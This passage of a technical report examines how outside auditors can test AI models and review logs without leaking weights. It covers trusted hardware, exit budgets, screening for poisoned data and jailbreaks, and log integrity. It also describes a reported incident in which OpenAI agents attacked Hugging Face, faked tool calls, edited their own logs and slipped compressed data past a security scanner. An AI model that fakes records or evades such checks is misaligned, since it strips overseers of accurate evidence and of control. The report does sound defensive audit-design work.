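The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and questions. The auditor then loads the tests, and the developer loads the model, into a trusted execution environment, which runs the tests and produces one overall result. The environment signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model and tests, and publishes it in a public log. When the developer later serves customers, it loads the model into another trusted execution environment, which runs the model only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each customer receives a signed statement linking the answer they got to the audited model.

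The catch is that the developer has to serve customers from protected machines too, which most do not do today.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud using Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their protected machine had no GPU and little memory, so they stored each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language, and repeated the runs on ordinary machines.

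| | Protected processor | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | Ordinary processor, same hourly price | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

At these speeds, an audit of 10,000 prompts with 500-token answers would take about a month and cost $290 on the protected machine, compared with 7 hours and $6 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put their overhead at 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but by their own prices, that is the ratio for an ordinary processor, and the protected run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run.

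These numbers reflect the lack of a GPU more than the protection, which roughly doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps 5 times. The later Blackwell measurements suggest it could be much lower.

Shrinking the model is a more serious problem. The design lets a developer audit the small version and sell the full one, with a signed statement that the small version was made from the full one, but that does not show that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the small version scored 7.5 percentage points lower on general knowledge, although the GPU run also allowed longer inputs, which may explain part of the difference. The rates of toxic answers were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%. A developer whose model barely passes an audit should not be able to rely on a shrunken copy.

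In the prototype, Amazon supplied both the cloud and the protected hardware, so one company again held two roles. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers. Customers could then rely on whichever maker they trust, and a forger would have to break every maker's hardware to convince them all. But the weights and secret tests would also be on every machine, so a thief could steal them by breaking any one. The approach therefore seems worthwhile for an open model with a public test, but not for a closed model.

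### Signals from inside the model

Everything so far gives the auditor only answers or scores, but some audits need activations and gradients.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a design presented at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, puts two barriers between the auditor and the weights. The auditor requests measurements of the model's internal calculations through a standard interface, which never returns the weights themselves. Everything the auditor takes away then passes through a controlled exit that limits how much can leave. The design offers three ways to divide control of the machines, so a developer can choose one it is willing to accept. According to the paper, the protected hardware is ready for use, but somebody still has to build and test the interface.

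The Brussels think tank Pour Demain has tested part of a similar design with Tinfoil, a company that provides protected computing. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how an auditor could record activations, change them to see how the answers change ("steering"), and calculate gradients with respect to the input. The auditor could also see which parts of the model handle each token. Exit controls restrict and monitor what the auditor exports.

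Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight protected H200 GPUs. This model is much closer to the running example than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is. Pour Demain read the activations with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. Protection slowed the model by 33.4% while its activations were being read, compared with 6.7% in ordinary use.

The cause is the one Asad and Grunseid found in their Blackwell tests, the delay on every command that the processor sends separately. The tool has to step in after each layer to copy the activations, so it cannot use recorded sequences of commands. Timings for another model separate the effects:

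| Setup | Protection off | Protection on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded commands, no tool | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Separate commands, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Separate commands, with tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The tool itself adds almost no running time, but the percentages don't include a larger slowdown from giving up recorded commands, which makes the model more than three times as slow even without protection. A protected run with the tool takes nearly five times as long as an ordinary run with neither protection nor the tool. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest sending separate commands only for the layers the auditor wants to read, which should recover much of the lost speed.

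This is acceptable for an audit because an auditor sends far fewer prompts than a product's customers do. McCann-Sayles and Verma report how fast the system ran, but not whether anyone tried to get weights past the exit controls, so the harder question of whether those controls work remains open.

### How much a controlled exit should release

A dishonest auditor can steal weights through such an output channel in two ways. The slower way is to infer the weights from genuine activations. The faster way is to write a program that reads the weights and disguises them as output it is allowed to release. For example, the program could put 4 bytes of the weights in a 4-byte field meant for a safety score.

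An exit budget limits both. Unlike an outbound cap, it restricts the total for the whole audit. It works however cleverly the thief encodes the data. If exactly B bits leave, the auditor receives one of 2ᴮ possible messages. For each message, the auditor can make only one best guess at the secret, so it can be right about at most 2ᴮ different secrets. If the secret consists of n random bits, then

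chance of recovering all of it ≤ 2ᴮ ÷ 2ⁿ = 2ᴮ⁻ⁿ

If the budget is even 100 bits too small, the chance is less than one in 10³⁰. Because weights are not random, a thief can compress them, so the developer should use the compressed size for n.

If a thief could compress the 2 terabytes tenfold, to 200 gigabytes, and the developer will risk losing a thousandth of that, the exit budget is 200 megabytes.

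| What the auditor takes out | Size of each | Number that fit in 200 megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Score for one prompt | 4 bytes | 50 million |
| Reasoning and answer of 2,000 tokens | 8 kilobytes | 25,000 |
| Activations of one layer for one token | 32 kilobytes | 6,250 |
| Activations of all 100 layers for one token | 3.2 megabytes | 62 |

Reconstructing one full-sized weight matrix would take about 16,000 input-output pairs, and this budget allows 3,125. A program written to steal weights would do better and could extract the full thousandth. The developer can prevent this by producing the signals itself through a fixed interface, as in the ICML design, so that the auditor's code never has access to the weights.

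Scores use far less of the budget than activations, and the auditor can shrink them further by rounding each one to a whole number from 0 to 100. Each score then takes 7 bits, and the total for 10,000 prompts falls from 40 kilobytes to below 9. An average over all the prompts takes only a few bytes.

A budget in bytes, like an outbound cap, does not protect short secrets such as decryption keys. An auditor who receives one layer's activations for a single token can work out the model's width by counting the values. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that developers may regard even the size of the weights as highly sensitive.

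The budget also does little to protect reasoning text. A rival could learn a good deal from 25,000 examples of a model's raw reasoning, which take up no more space than a few seconds of activations. Some audits need a lot of this text. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wants outsiders to examine versions of a model saved during training, because bad behaviour may appear partway through and be hidden by the end. According to MINT Research, Apollo suggests that evaluators read the text on machines that the developer controls and that limit how fast data can leave. The evaluators would take away their findings but not the reasoning text.

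A small budget makes the auditor's work harder, since a researcher who notices something odd in one layer will want to look at the others. The auditor can do most of this analysis inside the protected machine and, if the findings justify it, ask for a larger budget, which both sides must approve. As with outbound caps, the developer has to add up the budgets of all its auditors.

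## Exchanging training data and evaluation logs

An exit budget can protect weights because a thief needs most of the file before it is useful, but training data and evaluation logs are useful in small pieces. A rival can learn from a hundred graded answers, and one line of a log may contain a password that still works. The files can also contain personal information, such as the contractors' addresses and Social Security numbers at issue in the lawsuits against Mercor. They can also harm the recipient, since a dataset may include poisoned examples and the log of a hacking test may include working attack code.

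Encryption, scoped credentials and signed manifests protect training data and evaluation logs in transit, just as they protect weights. But the sender still has to decide which parts the recipient should see, and the recipient has to check whether the contents are safe and complete.

### Receiving training data

The SL5 draft treats data from outside as a possible attack. A delivery from a supplier would go through these steps:

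1. **Staging.** The files arrive in an area physically separate from the developer's internal systems.
2. **Automatic screening.** Software looks for poisoned examples, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other inputs meant to mislead a model. It screens everything a model might read, including test questions, code, configuration files, images and sound. Training data and infrastructure code face stricter thresholds.
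3. **Quarantine.** Anything the software flags, cannot process or finds ambiguous stays isolated.
4. **Human review.** A person examines quarantined material before the developer clears or rejects it. If there is too much, reviewers can take a sample large enough to test how well the detector works.
5. **Release.** Only data that has passed moves to the internal systems.

The developer keeps samples of the attacks it finds so it can study them. It also records which detector version screened which data, so it can rescreen old data when the detector improves.

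The draft is inconsistent about human review. Its overview requires both the software and a person to check all outside data before it leaves staging. But its detailed rules require a person to check only what the software has quarantined, so nobody looks at a poisoned example that the software misses.

That matters because the software will miss some. Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection an open research problem and consider the best current methods "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They require developers to invest in better methods but are not certain that good enough ones will appear. Staging prevents anyone from bypassing the check but doesn't improve the check itself.

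Even a fairly good detector creates a lot of work. Suppose a supplier sends 1 million examples, 200 of them poisoned, and the detector catches 90% of the poisoned ones but also flags 1% of the rest:

poisoned examples caught = 200 × 0.9 = 180

good examples flagged = 999,800 × 0.01 ≈ 9,998

Reviewers then have 10,178 examples to read, of which fewer than 2% are poisoned. At two minutes each, that takes 339 hours, and 20 poisoned examples still get through. These rates are invented, and a careful attacker would probably get more through, since they can test their examples on any detector they can buy.

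The 180 caught examples are most useful as clues to which other examples may be bad. If most of them came from three contractors' accounts, the developer should hold back everything from those accounts, including the examples that passed. The supplier therefore needs to label each example with an account number, but it can withhold the contractors' names.

Using a language model for screening creates another problem, because the material it reads may contain an attack on the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues warn of inputs written to compromise models that review code. The screening model should therefore have no network access, credentials or tools, and should return only a score and a category.

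### What to send from an evaluation log

Suppose the developer runs its trillion-parameter model on 1,000 short hacking tasks written by an outside organisation and publishes a success rate of 12%, which a reviewer wants to check. Each run produced a record of about 10 kilobytes, so the whole log is about 10 megabytes. That is small enough to email, but the developer should decide which fields to share instead of sending the whole file.

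| Field | What the reviewer gets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run number, date and hash of the model | Full text | Shows which runs took place and on which model |
| Settings, tools, time and token limits | Full text | The score means little without them |
| Task prompt | Hash | The test's owner wants it secret and can confirm the hash |
| Reasoning text | Access on the developer's machines | A rival could train on it |
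| Tool calls and results | Redacted text, with any attack code left on the developer's machines | Shows what the model did, but may contain credentials and internal addresses |
| Final answer | Hash, with the full text on the developer's machines | A successful answer is working attack code |
| Score and grader's reasons | Full text, minus quotations from the prompt or answer | The reviewer has to recount the scores |
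| Names of staff and graders | Labels such as "grader 4" | The reviewer only needs to know which runs the same person graded |
| Errors, restarts and repeated attempts | Full text | Shows whether the developer dropped bad runs |

The reviewer can count the 120 successes and check the settings from its own office. It then visits the developer to read the reasoning and answers for some of the runs. A government agency that wanted to know how dangerous the attack code was would need to see more of the answers, so the developer has to decide separately what each reviewer can see and where.

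Hashes hide long texts well but not short ones. A Social Security number has nine digits, so there are only a billion possibilities, and a fast graphics chip can hash them all in about a second. Someone who wants to know which number produced a given hash can simply try every one. To prevent this, the developer adds a random 32-byte value, called a salt, to the text before hashing it:

published value = hash(salt, text)

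The developer keeps the salt secret unless the reviewer later needs it to confirm the text. A long task prompt usually doesn't need a salt because it is too hard to guess.

Redaction software also misses passwords inside compressed or encrypted files if it searches only plain text. After the attack on Hugging Face, reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, examined the messages that OpenAI's agents had left for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts 5,855 files among these messages, often split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. About three-quarters of the files were compressed with the common program gzip, and 28 were encrypted. One agent noted that a security scanner had let compressed pieces through but then rejected its access token in plain text.

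The developer should cancel every credential that a test might have exposed, whether or not the redaction software found it in the log. Giving each credential its own label in the redacted text, such as "password 3", helps the reviewer see when the model used the same one twice.

Reasoning text needs the most care because there can be so much of it. The SL5 draft lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect, since a rival could use them to distil or reverse-engineer the model. At 4 bytes per token, the example log contains at most 2.5 million tokens. According to METR, many individual transcripts from the July incident ran to several million tokens, so one of them could contain more reasoning than all 1,000 runs in the example.

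### Leaked test questions

Every evaluation log that includes the test's prompts is another copy of the test, and that copy can end up in training data through a routine backup or error report.

Trask and colleagues report that leaked test questions entered models in both main stages of training, the first on huge amounts of general text and the later one that shapes how the model answers. A study they cite found that scores rise further as more of the test leaks.

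A simple formula gives an idea of the effect. If a model would normally answer a share t of the questions correctly, and has memorised the answers to a share m, then

measured score = m + (1 − m) × t

A model that would normally score 60% and has memorised a fifth of the answers scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%.

An evaluator can check for this by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing the scores on the two sets. With 1,000 questions in each set, the 8-point gap is nearly four times the standard error (the typical size of random variation) and is unlikely to be due to chance, but with 100 in each, it is only slightly larger than the standard error and could easily be due to chance. Making the new questions exactly as hard as the old ones is also difficult.

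Test makers can put a unique random string, called a canary, in every file. A developer can then remove any file containing the string from its training data. If the model can later complete the string, it was probably trained on a file containing it. A canary does not help if a developer deletes it or if someone copies the questions without it.

A leaked capability test makes a model look more capable than it is, while a leaked safety test can make it look safer than it is, because the model has learned to refuse the particular harmful requests in the test. The developer in the example should send prompts only as hashes, keep its test logs out of its training data, and tell the test's owner who has read the questions, so that the owner knows when to replace them.

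### Records that reveal changes

A reviewer also needs to know that nobody changed the log before sending it. A signature on the finished file isn't enough, since the developer could edit the file and then sign it. The developer can make later edits detectable by linking the records as it writes them:

link 1 = hash(record 1)

link n = hash(link n − 1, record n)

Changing record 500 changes link 500 and all the links after it. The developer could recalculate those links to hide the change, so it should send the newest link to the reviewer regularly, perhaps every hour. After that, it can't alter earlier records without the reviewer noticing. A link is only 32 bytes and reveals nothing useful about the contents.

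Redaction would normally break these links, because a redacted record has a different hash. The developer can avoid this by hashing each field with its own salt and then hashing the list of results. When it removes a field, it leaves the field's hash in place, so the reviewer can still check the rest of the record.

Linked hashes cannot show that a record was true when the software wrote it, and they preserve a false entry unchanged. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it had, in which agents had faked some tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The faked calls were small tests and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

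Where the software keeps the log also matters. The agents often edited log files inside their own containers (the isolated environments they ran in), but this did not affect the transcripts METR read, because a separate mechanism had recorded them. But container resets erased the records of an estimated 3–4% of the agents' activity after they had found the message board. A test system should log each command on a separate machine before running it, and that machine should accept new entries but refuse changes to old ones.

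### When the developer chooses what the auditor sees

A log with no false entries can still mislead if the developer shows only part of it. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. The study found that one leading company had tested 27 private versions of a model there and published the best version's score.

If the 27 versions are equally good and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. The published score would be a real result, so an auditor who saw only that log would find nothing wrong.

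Brundage and colleagues note that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. Readers of public reports often can't tell whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. Several remedies exist, and they work best together.

The developer can register each run before it starts by sending the auditor a number and a hash of the settings. It then has to account for every number afterwards, including those of failed and cancelled runs. This would have revealed the other 26 versions, but it doesn't help if the developer carries out some runs in secret.

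The auditor can choose which records to read. If it picks at random after the developer has sent the final link, the developer can't know which records to clean up. Suppose the developer has falsified 5% of the 1,000 records, in ways that a careful reader would notice. The chance that a random sample of 60 includes at least one is about

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The auditor can also compare the log with a record that someone else keeps or that the developer made for another purpose. Cloud bills, for example, might show ten times as much computing as the listed runs would have needed.

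For material too sensitive to send, Brundage and colleagues suggest both on-site reading and AI-written summaries or analyses. A summary is weaker evidence than the material itself, especially if the developer's own model writes it. Brundage and colleagues would also let the auditor publish a redacted report while the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators receive the full one. The company could correct factual errors but should not have undue influence over the conclusions.

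### The agent records OpenAI showed to METR and Redwood

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack tested some of these remedies. On 29 July 2026, two METR employees and one from Redwood agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. OpenAI planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice.

| Visit | Records available | How complete they were |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | At first about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries, later about 285 transcripts and 1.2 million entries | Unknown |
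| 5–6 August | The same, with more time to study them | The transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts and the 1.2 million entries | A bit over 90% of the board's activity |

The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted them, and the reviewers noticed no sign that it had. The reviewers could also question OpenAI's researchers, and spoke with nine in some depth. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request any further data. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

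The reviewers could not read so much text in six days, so OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its models, to analyse it. METR estimates that they used about $400,000 of credit. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised the rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR describes the model as often unreliable, and found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Some of the agents in the incident were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the reviewers, or that reading about agents working together had made it more inclined to do the same.

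The reviewers' test of completeness is worth copying. They checked the agents' transcripts against a second record of the same events, the messages those agents wrote on the board. During the second visit, 15 of 100 randomly chosen messages concerned the attack, and the reviewers could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25%, which METR thinks slightly understates the true share. OpenAI had picked the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third visit, it used a simple search for the board's name, which produced a much fuller set. The reviewers then traced 93 of 100 new random messages to the exact action that wrote them and another six to an agent, but could not find the writer of the last one.

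OpenAI controlled what material the reviewers could take off its premises. After the first visit, it sent their partly written draft to their outside accounts. It agreed from the start that they could describe the scope and terms of the review in general, but it could redact any other non-public information from their report. The reviewers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the published version to 30, and the reviewers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the reviewers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

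OpenAI also set the period that the transcripts covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7–13 July. METR says it began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The seven questions also covered less than METR had earlier proposed. It had suggested that independent investigators try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

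A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested that this might require a law.

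The criticism of the terms is fair, since OpenAI, the company under investigation, set the dates, selected the records and edited the report. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that it made some editing and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Still, the reviewers got much better data by stating in each draft what was missing. After the first visit, OpenAI decided against assembling a broader dataset because it would take too long, but it provided one soon after the reviewers warned in a draft that the transcripts covered only a minority of the activity.

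An auditor should therefore insist on the right to say publicly what it asked for and didn't get. METR's report also opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Readers can't check that, but they know that the reviewers saw the full version and were willing to vouch for the public one.

### The copyright case against OpenAI

The *New York Times* and other publishers and authors are suing OpenAI for using their work without permission. To prove their case, they wanted to inspect OpenAI's training data and its logs of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had the same objections a developer would have to an auditor's request, but in a lawsuit a court could overrule them.

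OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers and experts search its training data on two virtual machines it provided, instead of sending them the data. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of this material but not the folder structure and file names, and the lawyers said they could not reliably use the results without them. They also said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspapers had requested, and saw no reason to think that any files were missing.

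An auditor who works on a host's machine can lose that work through an ordinary mistake by either party. The auditor should be able to save its programs and results elsewhere every day, after the host has checked that they contain none of the host's secrets. An encrypted backup with the host would also work if the auditor kept the key and the host stored the backup on a separate machine.

On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, which had details that identify users, such as names, removed, and in early December she refused to reconsider (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, a selection that National Law Review (2026) called "cherry-picked". District Judge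 Sidney Stein upheld the order for the whole sample on 5 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026).

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that Wang found the conversations OpenAI wanted to leave out potentially relevant to the company's own defence that its use of the works was fair. Also, if OpenAI had handed over only 5,000 conversations that reproduced news articles, nobody could have said whether they came from a total of 10,000 or 20 million. An auditor who wants to know how often a model misbehaves therefore needs the ordinary conversations too.

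Wang relied on three safeguards for users' privacy: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and a protective order that restricts how the parties use the material. The sample is at most 0.2% of the total, but it is large enough to find fairly rare behaviour. Something that happens in one conversation in a million should appear about 20 times, although something that happens in one in 100 million would be missing from the sample about 82% of the time.

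De-identification is the weakest of the three on its own, because people tell chatbots about their jobs, illnesses and families, and a few of these details can identify someone without a name. The protective order addresses this risk by restricting what the recipients can do with the data. OpenAI still objected that the newspapers were invading its users' privacy, but it has since complied with the order, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*.

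In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. These dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Later logs could have made the earlier model look better than it was. An auditor should likewise ask for records from before and after any change to a model's safeguards.

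### Keeping and deleting records

OpenAI could produce those 88 million logs only because it had kept them. Deleting records early protects privacy, but an investigator may need them years later. Before a test begins, a developer should decide how long to keep each type of record, and it should suspend deletion as soon as it suspects an incident or expects a lawsuit.

Repairs can also destroy evidence. On 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI replaced an internal software server that its agents had been misusing. OpenAI says this erased all the messages the agents had left there. It attested that no critical steps were missing, but the reviewers could not check this because they saw only one transcript from before that date. The later message board survived, but by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had had administrator access to the server for at least a day. METR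 thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages much, but cannot rule it out. Before repairing a system, engineers should copy its records to a machine that the system cannot reach.

In the worked example, the developer might delete names and unneeded personal details within weeks, keep the full log encrypted for as long as it offers the model to customers and perhaps two years longer, and keep the hashes indefinitely. The reviewer could delete its redacted copy once the period for challenging its report ends.

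Deleting one person's information from a linked log normally breaks the links. The developer can prevent this by encrypting each person's details with a separate key before writing the record, and calculating the links from the encrypted text. To erase someone's details, the developer destroys that person's key. This makes the details unreadable without changing the encrypted text, so the links still match.

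The reviewer's copy is harder to account for, because reviewers create new files as they work. METR's analysis produced well over a thousand pages of AI-written notes, many of which presumably contain extracts from the transcripts. An agreement that requires the reviewer to delete "the log" should also cover notes, backups, search indexes and anything the reviewer has sent to an AI service. As with a cloud provider's copy of the weights, the developer has to rely mostly on the reviewer's record of the deletion.

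If a supplier asks a developer to delete training data, the developer can erase the files, but a model already trained on them may still reproduce parts of them. Removing their influence reliably usually means retraining the model without them, which few developers would do for a single supplier. The supplier should therefore settle what the developer may train on before sending the full dataset, and provide only a small sample until then.
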